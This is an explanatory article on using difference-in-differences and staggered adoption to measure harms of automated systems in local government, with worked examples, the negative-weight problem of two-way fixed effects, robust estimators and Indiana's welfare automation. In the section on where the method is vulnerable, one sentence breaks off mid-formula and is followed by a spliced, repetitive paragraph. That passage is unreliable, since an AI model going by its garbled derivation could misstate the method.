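# Measuring the harms of AI in local government by comparing early and late adopters

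## What uneven adoption can reveal about harm

Local governments increasingly use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which report of child neglect to investigate or where to send a patrol car. Some of these automated decision systems settle cases on their own, while others give an official a score, an alert or a draft to act on. Cities, counties and police forces adopt them at different dates, a pattern researchers call staggered adoption. While one county uses a system and its neighbor still follows the old procedure, researchers can compare what happens to the residents of each. They usually use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in the comparison places from the change over the same period in the adopting places. If certain conditions hold, the result measures the system's effect on the people subject to it without an experiment.

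### The systems and how widely governments use them

Benefit systems check a claim against wage records and other files, then approve it, refuse it or flag it as possible fraud. According to Frueh (2025), in *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI*, Michigan wrongly accused around 40,000 residents of unemployment insurance fraud based on one such system, which combined a faulty algorithm with inadequate human oversight. In child protection, software computes a risk score from a family's past dealings with public agencies. When someone phones a hotline to report a child left alone, the worker who takes the call weighs this score in deciding whether to send an investigator.

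Police forces use several kinds of sensor. Gunshot detection uses microphones on rooftops and street poles. When several pick up the same bang, software works out the location from small differences in arrival time, and the police send a car. Face recognition compares a still from, say, a store's security camera with police photographs and returns the closest matches. Plate readers photograph passing cars and check their plates against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles.

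Chatbots answer residents directly, and Quinlan (2026) reports in *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* that some cities are now connecting theirs to municipal maps so that residents can ask geographical questions. Staff use AI assistants out of public view to work on emails, minutes and reports. In Will County, Illinois, the sheriff's office uses Draft One, a report-writing program from the police supplier Axon, and ten other county departments use AI tools, according to Beecher Local's *Will County Survey Reveals Widespread AI Use as It Drafts Governance Policy* (2026).

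Staff assistants account for most of the recent growth. Among US counties that answered a survey issued in December 2025, 34% already used generative AI (systems that produce text or images), 23% planned to within twelve months and 29% had no plans, according to the National Association of Counties' *2026 County CIO Insights* (2026). Surveys of employees give higher figures. In a January 2025 poll of 2,000 US state and local government employees, 46% used AI tools at work and 17% used them daily (Young, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce*, 2025). *Is generative AI really changing public sector work* (2026) found that 70% of the public-sector workers surveyed in the United States used generative AI, against 65% in the European Union and 55% in the United Kingdom. That sample came from Prolific, an online panel whose members may well adopt new software sooner than their colleagues.

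Smaller communities lag behind in using AI. WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026) summarizes a University of Wisconsin Oshkosh survey that went to 579 Wisconsin cities and villages and drew 92 replies. Of the leaders who replied, 16% used AI frequently and 49% occasionally. These users' communities averaged 7,403 residents, compared with 2,279 where leaders used it rarely or never. Only 2% of the users applied it to large and complex problems such as benefits backlogs.

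The systems with the most serious consequences are thus the rarer ones, and surveys about "AI" count them poorly. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) gives a partial breakdown for England. Of the third of councils that replied to the survey in the winter of 2024–25, 83% used or were exploring generative AI, 28% perceptive AI (which recognizes faces, license plates or sounds) and 20% predictive AI (which forecasts an outcome for an individual). For American policing, CLOSUP's *Michigan local leaders report significant increases in police surveillance technology use* (2025) compares a 2024 survey of the state's local governments with one from 2015.

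Researchers need to know when a government started using an AI tool to compare conditions before and after. A benefits system or a set of microphones has a contract and a starting date, but an AI assistant used by staff may have neither. Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026), in *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, surveyed 35 mostly senior employees of small Pennsylvania governments and concluded that AI "arrived rather than being formally adopted", often through individual employees and sometimes on personal accounts.

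### Why laboratory accuracy does not settle the matter

A developer tests a system by running it on cases with known answers and counting how often the output matches them. This measures the output's accuracy, but harm depends on what officials do with the output.

Suppose a benefits system wrongly flags 20 of every 1,000 entitled claimants. In one county, a caseworker phones everyone flagged and clears 18 of the 20, so two lose their benefits. In another, a flag stops payment automatically, and all 20 lose theirs. The system's error rate in the laboratory is the same for both counties, but the harm differs tenfold. That rate also doesn't account for the procedure the system replaced. If caseworkers working unaided used to refuse 30 of every 1,000 entitled claimants, even the second county has improved. Checking varies widely in practice. In Young's poll, 42% of employees said that staff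 reviewed AI-generated content always or most of the time, while 28% said rarely or never.

A system may also predict the wrong thing accurately. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, discuss the Silicon Valley Triage Tool, which Santa Clara County, California, developed to identify homeless people likely to become costly users of public services and give them priority for permanent housing. Such a tool could forecast costs perfectly, and so pass any accuracy test, yet still overlook young people, who cost little now and may suffer more in the long run. It could also overlook women and immigrants if they cost less for reasons unrelated to need.

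There is still little evidence from actual use. In 2021, Levy and colleagues described empirical work on the impact of public-sector algorithms as "nascent". Fenning's *AI in Local Government* (2026) reviewed 101 published case studies from British local government and still found a lack of robust quantitative evidence of impact.

Harm covers several outcomes, and researchers have to specify which ones they measure. The most obvious is error, such as a wrongful denial (refusing a benefit or service to someone entitled to it), a false face match, or a gunshot alert when nobody fired a gun. Another is inequity in who bears the errors and the scrutiny. Rotterdam introduced a system in 2017 to score welfare recipients on their likelihood of committing fraud, and it flagged young women who were raising children and spoke poor Dutch as high risk, as Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues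 recount. The city suspended it in 2021 after an external ethics review. An average can hide this kind of harm. If wrongful denials fall from 50 to 40 per 1,000 for nine-tenths of claimants but rise from 50 to 90 for the remaining tenth, the overall rate still falls from 50 to 45.

There are also consequences for citizens, such as unpaid rent, an arrest, a visit from an investigator, or giving up on a claim. The same mistaken refusal can have very different consequences depending on whether the office reverses it within a week or lets it stand for a year. Levy and colleagues point out that people with the fewest resources have the most contact with these agencies, often without notice of the algorithm or any way to opt out. The heaviest consequences therefore tend to fall on those least able to absorb them.

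### The counterfactual and the effect on adopters

Let Y be a county's wrongful denials per 1,000 cases. In any period the county has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the rate if it uses the system, and Y(0), the rate if it does not. The effect of the system in that county and period is Y(1) − Y(0). For a county that has adopted the system, the records contain Y(1) at best. Y(0) is then the counterfactual, the rate the same county would have had in the same period without the system. Nobody can observe it, so every method of estimating harm has to estimate it.

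Let the subscript 1 stand for the period before adoption and 2 for the period after, and let D = 1 mark adopting counties and D = 0 comparison counties. The average effect on adopters is

E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | D = 1],

where E means the average and the upright bar means "among". This is the mean effect in the places and periods that used the system. It need not hold for counties that have stayed away from it.

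Difference-in-differences fills in the missing Y₂(0) by assuming parallel trends: without the system, outcomes in adopting and comparison counties would have changed by the same amount. In symbols,

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0].

The comparison assumes that, without AI, outcomes in the adopting counties would have changed by the same amount as outcomes in the comparison counties. The comparison counties' change can be calculated from their records, but the adopting counties' change without AI can't be observed, because they did adopt. The two groups may start at different levels, so the fact that AI users in Wisconsin live in larger towns doesn't by itself bias the comparison. The comparison is biased if the larger towns were also changing faster, and early adopters often differ from late ones in such ways.

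### A worked example

Take two groups of counties with the following wrongful denials per 1,000 cases. The numbers are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting counties | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Comparison counties | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Gap between them | 10 | 22 | +12 |

Wrongful denials rose by 8 per 1,000 cases in the comparison counties, which had no system. Under parallel trends, the rate in the adopting counties would have risen from 50 to 58. It reached 70, so the estimated effect is 70 − 58 = 12 additional wrongful denials per 1,000 cases. In an agency that decides 10,000 cases a year, that is 120 more people wrongly denied each year.

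A before-and-after comparison uses only the adopting counties and gives 70 − 50 = 20. This includes the increase of 8 that would have happened without the system, perhaps because a recession brought in more claims than caseworkers could handle properly. A simple cross-section uses only the later period and gives 70 − 48 = 22, which includes the gap of 10 that existed before any county installed the system. Both methods overestimate the harm here, but in other data they could as easily underestimate it or show harm where there was none. If the comparison counties had risen by 25 while the adopting counties still rose from 50 to 70, the estimated effect would be 20 − 25 = −5, and the system would appear to have reduced harm.

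Before-and-after claims are common in public discussion of these systems. Yigitcanlar and colleagues, who found 262 uses of AI in 170 local governments around the world, mention that Chicago reportedly cut gun violence by 25% in 2018 by using sensors and automation to pinpoint crime hotspots. Estimating how much the sensors contributed requires comparing that fall with the change in shootings over the same months in similar places that had none.

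The notation shows exactly where the method is vulnerable. The difference-in-differences estimate equals

Uneven adoption lets researchers compare how a harm changed in local governments that adopted AI early (D = 1) with how it changed in those that adopted late (D = 0). Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the level of harm before and after the early adopters began using AI, with (1) marking the outcome with AI and (0) the outcome without it. If late adopters had not yet started using AI in the second period, and AI had no effect before it was adopted, the expected difference between the two groups' changes is E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | D = 1] + { E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0] }. The first term is AI's average effect on harm among early adopters. The term in braces is the difference between the changes the two groups would have seen without AI, so the comparison isolates AI's effect only if those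 changes would have been the same on average.

The part outside the braces is the average effect on adopters. The part inside is the difference between the two groups' trends without the system, which is zero under parallel trends. If the adopting counties were heading for a rise of 15 without the system, the braces contain 15 − 8 = 7, and the true effect is 5 rather than the estimated 12. The formula also holds only if the system changed nothing before its official start and had no effect on the comparison counties. Displacement breaks the second condition, for instance when car thieves avoid a town with plate readers and steal in the next one.

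The estimate also depends on whether trends are compared in points or in percentages. The comparison counties' rise of 8 is also a rise of one-fifth. If the adopting counties would have risen by one-fifth too, their counterfactual is 60, and the effect is 10. When the groups start at different levels and rates are changing, trends cannot be parallel in both points and percentages, so a researcher has to argue for one or the other.

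### Event studies, clusters and cohorts

Real studies usually cover more than two periods. An event study uses them to estimate the gap between adopting and comparison places in each period before and after adoption, relative to the gap in the last period before the system started. In the example, that baseline gap was 10. If the gap was also 10 in each of the three preceding years, the estimates for those years are all zero, which is consistent with parallel trends. If it was 1, then 4, then 7, it was already widening by 3 a year, and about 3 of the 12 would probably have come without the system. The estimates after adoption show how the harm develops. An estimate of 12 in the first year and 2 in the third suggests temporary start-up problems, whereas 12 and then 20 suggests that harm accumulates. Zero estimates before adoption don't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel, because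 something else may change at the same time as adoption. A county that lays off caseworkers in the month it starts using the software will look normal until that month.

The certainty of the estimate depends on how the observations are clustered. A cluster is a group of observations that share an adoption decision or shocks, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose a study covers 500 cases in each of 20 counties. Cases from one county resemble one another because they share managers and budget cuts. A rule of thumb from survey sampling divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same cluster. With m = 500 and a correlation of only 0.02, the divisor is about 11, and the 10,000 cases carry roughly as much information as 910 independent ones. The relevant cluster can be larger than a county. When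 a state installs one system in all its offices, thousands of claims reflect a single adoption decision. Something similar may apply in Scotland, where councils benefit from coordinated national AI programs, as Eichler (2026) notes in *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils*.

An adoption cohort consists of all places that adopted in the same period. In NACo's county survey, 34% of counties were already using generative AI and 23% planned to start within a year, which roughly corresponds to an earlier and a later cohort. Until the later counties start, they can serve as comparisons for the earlier ones. These not-yet-adopters are often better comparisons than never-adopters, the places that do not adopt at any point in the study, because they also wanted the system. Once they have started, their outcomes no longer show what happens without it. Effects can also differ between cohorts,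 since a county that bought in 2019 may have bought cruder software than one that bought in 2025. Careful studies therefore estimate each cohort's effect against places that have not adopted, and then average the results. For years most researchers instead put all cohorts into one regression, which can produce a negative estimate of harm even when the system did harm in every place that used it.

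## How the standard regression can get the sign of an effect wrong

The regression in question has one constant for each place and one for each period, hence its name, two-way fixed effects regression. For place i in period t,

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here Y is the outcome, for instance wrongful denials per 1,000 cases, and D is 1 in the places and periods that have the system and 0 elsewhere. The place constant α absorbs permanent differences between counties, such as a poorer population. The period constant γ absorbs changes that affect all counties equally, such as a recession. ε is the part of the outcome that remains unexplained. The computer picks the constants and β to make the sum of the squared values of ε as small as possible. For decades, researchers read β as the average effect on adopters.

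They had good reasons. With two groups and two periods, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate exactly, so the regression would return the same 12 additional wrongful denials as the invented example above. Unlike the hand calculation, it handles any number of counties, years and adoption dates in one line of code and supplies a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, found the regression in 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019. In political science, Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, found it in 64 of 102 comparable articles. Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust*, counted 751 difference-in-differences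 papers in the leading finance and accounting journals between 2000 and 2019, 366 of which studied staggered adoption.

According to *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2023), most applied researchers took β to be "some kind of average" of effects that differ from place to place. It is, but least squares sets the weights in that average, and some of them can be negative.

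### Adopters as comparisons

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that β is a weighted average of every possible difference-in-differences estimate from two groups and two periods in the data. Some of these compare adopters with never-adopters, and others compare early adopters with late ones before the late ones start. Both kinds are sound if trends are parallel. But the average also includes comparisons in which late adopters start using the system and the comparison group is early adopters who have had it for years. Goodman-Bacon's short guide for practitioners, *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (2019), points out that every place is in the comparison group somewhere in the calculation.

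The regression can use a county that already has the system to estimate what happens without it. Between two periods in which the county has the system throughout, its D does not change, just as in a county that never had it. If the effect is one fixed number β, the county's outcome changes only because γ changes, so it is a good guide to the general trend. If the effect changes between the two periods, the county's outcome includes that change too, and the comparison subtracts it as though it were part of the general trend. Econometricians call these comparisons with earlier adopters "forbidden comparisons".

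Another way to see the problem is to ask how much each individual effect counts. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, showed that under parallel trends the expected value of β is a weighted sum of the effects in all the places and periods that have the system. The weights add up to 1, and when all places are the same size each weight is proportional to

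Dᵢₜ − D̄ᵢ − D̄ₜ + D̄,

where D̄ᵢ is the share of periods in which place i has the system, D̄ₜ the share of places that have it in period t, and D̄ the share over the whole data set. For an observation with the system, D is 1, so the weight is negative whenever D̄ᵢ + D̄ₜ exceeds 1 + D̄. That happens in places that have used the system for most of the study, in periods when most places use it. In a staggered rollout these are the early adopters in the final years, whose long exposure makes them the most informative cases about lasting harm.

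### The three-period example

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille illustrate the sign error with the smallest case in which it can occur. An early group adopts the system in period 2, and a late group of the same size adopts it in period 3. In the early group, the system causes 1 extra error per 1,000 cases in period 2 and 4 in period 3. In the late group, it causes 1 in period 3. Without the system, errors per 1,000 cases would rise by 1 each period in both groups, so the trends are parallel. The error levels in the following table are invented.

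| Errors per 1,000 cases | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, as recorded | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| Early group, without the system | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Late group, as recorded | 30 | 31 | 33 |
| Late group, without the system | 30 | 31 | 32 |

The system did harm everywhere, and the average harm over the three cases of use is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.

Since there are no never-adopters, β averages just two comparisons. From period 1 to period 2, errors rose by 2 in the early group, which was adopting, and by 1 in the late group, which was not. The difference is 1, the true harm. From period 2 to period 3, the late group adopted and its errors rose by 2, while errors in the early group, now the comparison, rose by 4. The difference is −2. Only 1 of that 4 is the general trend. The other 3 come from the early group's harm getting worse, and the regression subtracts them from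 the late group's harm of 1. The two comparisons count equally here, so β = (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5.

Calculating the weights leads to the same result. The early group has the system in 2/3 of its periods and the late group in 1/3. The share of groups with the system is 0 in the first period, 1/2 in the second and 1 in the third, which averages to 1/2.

| | D − D̄ᵢ − D̄ₜ + D̄ | Weight | Harm | Contribution |
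|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, period 2 | 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Early group, period 3 | 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6 | −1/2 | 4 | −2 |
| Late group, period 3 | 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The middle column of fractions adds up to 1/3, and dividing each fraction by 1/3 gives the weights. The contributions sum to −0.5, which implies that the system prevents one error in every 2,000 cases, when it actually causes four. If the early group's harm in period 3 had been 10 instead of 4, β would have been −3.5, so greater harm to that group in that period makes the system look better. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille trace the negative weight to extrapolation. The place and period constants alone predict a D of 7/6 for the early group in period 3. Adoption cannot exceed 1, so the group counts as falling short of the prediction even though it has fully adopted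 the system.

### Why harms that grow are the dangerous case

The regression can make a harm that occurs everywhere look like a benefit only if the harm changes over time after adoption. Differences between places can bias the estimate but cannot reverse its sign. Suppose the harm were a steady 4 in the early group and 1 in the late group. The regression would return 4 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is below the true average of 3 but has the right sign. The early group's harm does not change between periods 2 and 3, so it drops out when that group serves as a comparison. In staggered rollouts generally, as long as each place's effect stays constant after adoption, each comparison returns the effect in the place that was adopting, and the regression averages these effects with positive weights.

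The direction of the bias depends on whether the harm grows or fades over time. If the harm fades, say from 4 to 1 in the early group while the late group starts at 4, the regression returns 4 − 0.5 + 2 = 5.5, although the true average is 3. The regression therefore exaggerates harms that fade, and its estimates of harms that grow are too small or even negative. Either pattern is plausible for automated decisions. Caseworkers may learn within months which alerts to ignore, but an agency that stops replacing experienced staff after buying the software has fewer people each year who can catch its mistakes. Researchers seldom know beforehand which pattern to expect, and governments would most want to know about the harms that grow.

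A study of American drug policy shows how much an estimated effect can depend on the model. Some states charge the person who supplied a fatal dose with homicide. Kung, Martin and Lok (2026), in *Regression Not-to-the-Mean*, compared overdose deaths in the 50 states before and after the first such prosecution that the media reported. When they assumed a single constant effect, the risk of death after a first prosecution was 0.977 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.866 to 1.101), so they detected no effect. When they let the effect vary with the time since the first prosecution, the ratios averaged 0.728 and ranged from 0.507 to 0.979. In a logistic version of the model, the constant-effect ratio was 1.064, an apparent increase in deaths, while the separate ratios averaged 0.739. Kung and colleagues found that the negative weights tended to fall on states with early prosecutions.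 The duration-specific estimates also depend on parallel trends, and a fall of more than a quarter is a large effect to attribute to press reports of prosecutions. The example is therefore better evidence that the two models conflict than that the prosecutions saved lives.

### Estimating each cohort's effect separately

Since about 2018, econometricians have proposed several ways to compare each cohort of adopters with places that have not adopted, but none of these methods corrects for violations of parallel trends.

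Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, begin by defining the quantity they want before choosing any regression. Let S be the period in which a place starts using the system. The cohort-by-period effect is the average effect in period t on the places that started in period s:

ATT(s, t) = E[Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) | S = s].

The letters ATT stand for "average treatment effect on the treated". When no adjustment for differences between counties is necessary, the estimate is an ordinary difference-in-differences,

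ATT(s, t) = E[Yₜ − Yₛ₋₁ | S = s] − E[Yₜ − Yₛ₋₁ | S > t].

The left-hand average is the cohort's change from s − 1, the last period before it adopted, to period t. The right-hand average is the change over the same span in places that have not adopted by t, including those that never do. Callaway and Sant'Anna call this span the "long difference". It starts at s − 1 because that is the last period in which we observe the cohort without the system. Assuming parallel trends, we can estimate the missing outcome by starting from the cohort's outcome in s − 1 and adding the comparison group's change from s − 1 to s, then its change from s to s + 1, and so on up to t.

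If counties with high unemployment, for example, were on a different trend from the rest, a researcher can assume parallel trends only among similar counties. Callaway and Sant'Anna do this by giving more weight to comparison counties whose characteristics are common in the adopting cohort.

A study with 5 cohorts and 10 periods yields dozens of such effects, too many to read one by one. The researcher can average them by time since adoption, which shows whether harm accumulates; by cohort, which shows whether early adopters fared worse than late ones; or by calendar period. The usual overall figure weights each effect by the number of adopting observations behind it. In the three-period example, each of the three harms would get a weight of 1/3 and the average would be 2, if the researcher could estimate all three.

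### Event studies, imputation and stacking

Forbidden comparisons can also bias event studies. Researchers commonly estimate these by replacing D in the regression with indicators for each period relative to adoption, such as "two periods before" or "one period after". Each coefficient can then pick up effects from other periods. This includes the coefficients for periods before adoption, which researchers use to test for parallel trends. Lal (2025), in *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?*, simulated three cohorts whose effects followed very different paths over time and whose adoption was random, so that parallel trends held by construction. The pooled event study nonetheless suggested that trends had diverged before adoption, which might have led a careful analyst to reject a valid study.

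Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham's remedy is to give every cohort its own event study within one regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₛ Σₖ τₛₖ · 1[place i adopted in s, and t = s + k] + εᵢₜ,

where the square bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The sum leaves out k = −1, the last period before adoption, which is the baseline. It also leaves out the never-adopters or, if there are none, the last cohort to adopt, and these places form the comparison group. When the last cohort plays this part, the data have to stop before it starts using the system. The coefficient τₛₖ is cohort s's effect k periods after adoption. Averaging τₛₖ across cohorts, in proportion to their size, gives a clean event study.

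Imputation takes a different route to the same end. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, fill in the missing counterfactual for every adopting observation:

1. Take only the observations without the system, from never-adopters and from adopters before their start date, and estimate the place and period constants from these.
2. For each observation with the system, add its place constant and its period constant. The sum is the imputed outcome without the system, Ŷᵢₜ(0).
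3. Subtract that from the recorded outcome and average the differences Yᵢₜ − Ŷᵢₜ(0), with whatever weights the question calls for.

John Gardner's two-stage procedure starts with the same step, then subtracts the estimated constants from all outcomes and regresses the remainder on D. The two methods normally give the same point estimate, as Proserpio (2026) confirmed by computing both in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*

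Stacking is the most direct fix. The researcher builds a small data set for each cohort, containing that cohort and places without the system over the same years, and joins these data sets end to end. One regression, with separate place and period constants for each small data set, produces a single estimate. Freedman and colleagues recommend thinking of any staggered rollout as a collection of simple experiments that the analyst admits or rejects one at a time. But least squares still sets the weights across the cohorts. Chiu and colleagues note that these weights are not negative but generally do not match the sizes of the cohorts, so the result is not quite the average effect on adopters.

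The methods also use different baselines. Callaway and Sant'Anna measure change from the single period before adoption. Imputation uses the average of all earlier periods, which makes it more precise but requires trends to have been parallel throughout those periods. The single-period baseline may be safer for a county whose records span ten years, two recessions and a change of case definitions.

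### What no estimator can recover in period 3

In the example, imputation uses only the three observations without the system: the early group in period 1 (20 errors) and the late group in periods 1 and 2 (30 and 31 errors). The late group's errors rose by 1 from period 1 to period 2, so the early group's estimated errors in period 2 without the system are 20 + 1 = 21. The early group recorded 22 errors, so the estimated harm is 1 error, which is correct.

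In period 3 both groups have the system, so there are no observations without it from which to estimate γ for that period. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway 2022) states this limit for imputation in general. If errors would have risen by 1 without the system, the harm in period 3 was 4 in the early group and 1 in the late group. If they would have risen by 2, the harms were 3 and 0. If they would have risen by 5, the system did no harm in the early group and prevented 3 errors in the late group. The recorded figures fit all three cases equally well and show only that the early group's effect exceeded the late group's by 3.

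A careful analysis of the example therefore gives an estimate of 1 for the harm in the early group's first period and no estimate for period 3. That is half the true average harm of 2, and it leaves out the worst of the harm. Still, the estimate has the right sign, and it is clear which effect it measures. The standard regression seems to get more from the same data only because it assumes that the effect never changes, which is false here.

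A third group that never adopts would provide the missing comparison. Suppose it is the same size as the others and records 40, 41 and 42 errors. Between periods 1 and 3, the early group's errors rose by 6 and the third group's by 2, which leaves a harm of 4. Between periods 2 and 3, the late group's errors rose by 2 and the third group's by 1, which leaves a harm of 1. Together with the early group's harm of 1 in period 2, these give the correct average of 2. The standard regression's estimate also improves, but it is still too low. The weight on the early group's harm of 4 goes from −1/2 to 0, the other two harms each get a weight of 1/2, and β is 1. The regression can therefore ignore the long-run harm completely even when no weight is negative. A statewide rollout that ends with every county on the system has no group that never adopts, so the years when every county uses the system can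 add nothing to an estimate of the average effect unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

### When the old regression is harmless

The old regression needs only parallel trends to give the average effect on adopters if all adopters start on the same date and some places never adopt. This also holds if the effect is the same in every place and period. Jakiela (2021) stresses in *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* that negative weights are not a defect in that case, because they correct for the part of the effect that the place and period constants have absorbed. A large enough group of never-adopters and enough years of data from before adoption rule out negative weights.

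In cases between these, researchers can test how much the negative weights affect the estimate. Jakiela studied 15 African countries that abolished primary school fees between 1994 and 2013. In the regression for primary school enrollment, 50 of the 193 country-years after abolition had negative weights, and 44 of those 50 came from the first five countries to act. She then re-estimated the effect with data ending in successively later years. The share of negative weights rose from 3% to 26%, but the estimate stayed close to its final value of about 20 percentage points, so the negative weights did not explain it. For secondary enrollment, the regression showed no effect, but a direct test rejected the assumption that the effect was constant. This is expected, because children who enter primary school when it becomes free take years to reach secondary school, so the effect must grow over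 time.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille offer a single number for the same purpose. It is the absolute value of β divided by the standard deviation of the weights, with the weights rescaled to average 1. This gives the smallest standard deviation of the true effects that would allow the average effect to have the opposite sign to β. In the three-period example it is 0.5/1.87, or about 0.27 errors per 1,000. Nobody could rule out differences that small between counties, so even someone who did not know the true harms would have no reason to trust the estimate of −0.5.

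Lal proposes a formal test of whether the cohorts follow the same path after adoption. If they do, the pooled event study is sound and more precise than the alternatives. The test nearly always detected differences between cohorts in his simulations, which had plenty of data, but with 12 counties it may miss a real difference.

The main argument for the standard regression is its precision. If effects are constant, comparisons that use earlier adopters as controls contain information, which the new estimators discard. Suppose the true harm is 12 wrongful denials per 1,000, and the regression estimates it correctly with a standard error of 5. The estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero, above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. If a robust estimator raises the standard error by 40%, to 7, the same estimate is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. Recovering the lost precision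 would take about twice as many counties.

### How often published conclusions change

Several groups have re-estimated published studies to see whether this matters in practice. Baker, Larcker and Wang did so in finance and accounting and concluded that in many cases the new estimates, or the inferences from them, differed substantially from those in the original papers. Chiu and colleagues found less cause for concern when they replicated 49 political science studies. The imputation estimate always had the same sign as the published one, but the number of results that were not statistically significant rose from 1 to 12. Only 13 of the 49 studies had staggered adoption. Chiu and colleagues could run a wider set of robust estimators on 11 of these, and in 3 of the 11 at least one estimate had the opposite sign.

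*How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull 2026) is the largest re-estimation exercise and covers economics. Hull had AI agents search about 16,000 journal records and re-estimate 1,430 staggered-adoption results from 116 papers. Proserpio applied Hull's protocol to two business journals and obtained 355 results from 40 papers. Both used imputation and an averaging estimator like Callaway and Sant'Anna's.

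| | Field | Results re-estimated | Sign changes: averaging | Sign changes: imputation | Mean standard error relative to old regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | Political science | 49 studies | Not comparable | 0% | 1.25 (imputation) |
| Hull | Economics | 1,430 | 14.9% | 12.0% | 1.40 (averaging), 1.09 (imputation) |
| Proserpio | Business | 355 | 25.1% | 18.0% | 1.61 (averaging), 1.30 (imputation) |

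Many of these sign changes are noise in estimates that were already close to zero. In economics, the sign changed and the two estimates differed significantly in only about 4% of comparisons with averaging and 3% with imputation. Hull also estimated that the old regression would return a statistically significant effect of the wrong sign 2.4% or 0.7% of the time, depending on which estimator he took as the standard. This seems to be because negative weights are usually small. In the typical specification, about 8% of adopting observations had a negative weight, and these weights together made up 1.4% of the total.

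Significant reversals were more common in the business journals, at 10.2% and 7.2%. Proserpio found that the old and new estimates disagreed mostly in data sets where units enter or leave over time. The correlations between the estimates were 0.92 and 0.99 in complete panels, but 0.47 and 0.55 in incomplete ones. These figures are based on only about 30 papers, and Proserpio shows that dropping a single paper can shift them noticeably. Their direction agrees with Hull's results, though. In economics, sign changes were more frequent where more places had the system from the outset, and less frequent where more places never adopted it.

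These rates are less reassuring for rollouts of automated systems in local government than for published research as a whole, because such rollouts often have the features that go with reversals. A state may end up with every office on the system, or police forces may stop reporting data partway through. Hull and Proserpio also both exclude results that rest on too few clusters, such as those with fewer than ten effective clusters, because these estimates are unstable. This removed eight papers entirely from Proserpio's sample, all of which studied adoption that varied across only a few states or other clusters. A study of a single state that installed a benefits system in three waves would also be excluded.

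*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports the results of AI agents re-running published analyses under many alternative specifications. One of the published studies had staggered adoption, few clusters and a statistically significant effect. The entire published coefficient came from comparisons with places that had already adopted. Of the 108 informative alternatives, 78% had the opposite sign, and none was significant in the published direction. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator gave the opposite sign in 99% of its specifications. The original regression was also no longer significant (p = 0.15) when the agents calculated its uncertainty at the level at which adoption varied.

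## Indiana's automated welfare offices, 2007 to 2009

Between October 2007 and May 2008, Indiana replaced local welfare caseworkers with online forms, call centers and computerized task queues in 59 of its 92 counties. It halted the rollout before it reached the other 33, whereas every place in the three-period example ended up with the system. The change affected food stamps (vouchers for groceries, officially SNAP), cash welfare for poor families with children (TANF) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared enrollment in the two groups of counties. American Economic Journal: Economic Policy now lists their working paper as forthcoming, so the final estimates may differ from those of 2023.

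### From caseworkers to a task queue

Indiana Governor Mitch Daniels blamed fraud, errors and poor service for what he called "America's worst welfare system." In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, according to Justice David's (2016) ruling for the state's highest court in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*. The plan followed a Texas model in which people applied remotely. In 2007 Texas canceled a contract for computerized eligibility decisions after a two-county rollout wrongly ended thousands of cases.

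Under the old procedure, each caseworker had a list of families, met them in the local office and guided them through the forms. IBM took over about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees. In the automated counties, these workers took tasks from a computerized queue, so a client who phoned twice spoke to two different people. Clients had to resubmit papers that the old offices held only as hard copies, for IBM to scan. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the denial notice did not explain the mistake. One missing document was enough for a denial, and the number of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 in early 2009.

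Indiana used workflow automation, not machine learning. The software moved documents and tasks between people, and state officials still made the final decisions. Because the software did not learn from past cases to predict anything about a family, Indiana's experience can't show how much harm an inaccurate prediction does.

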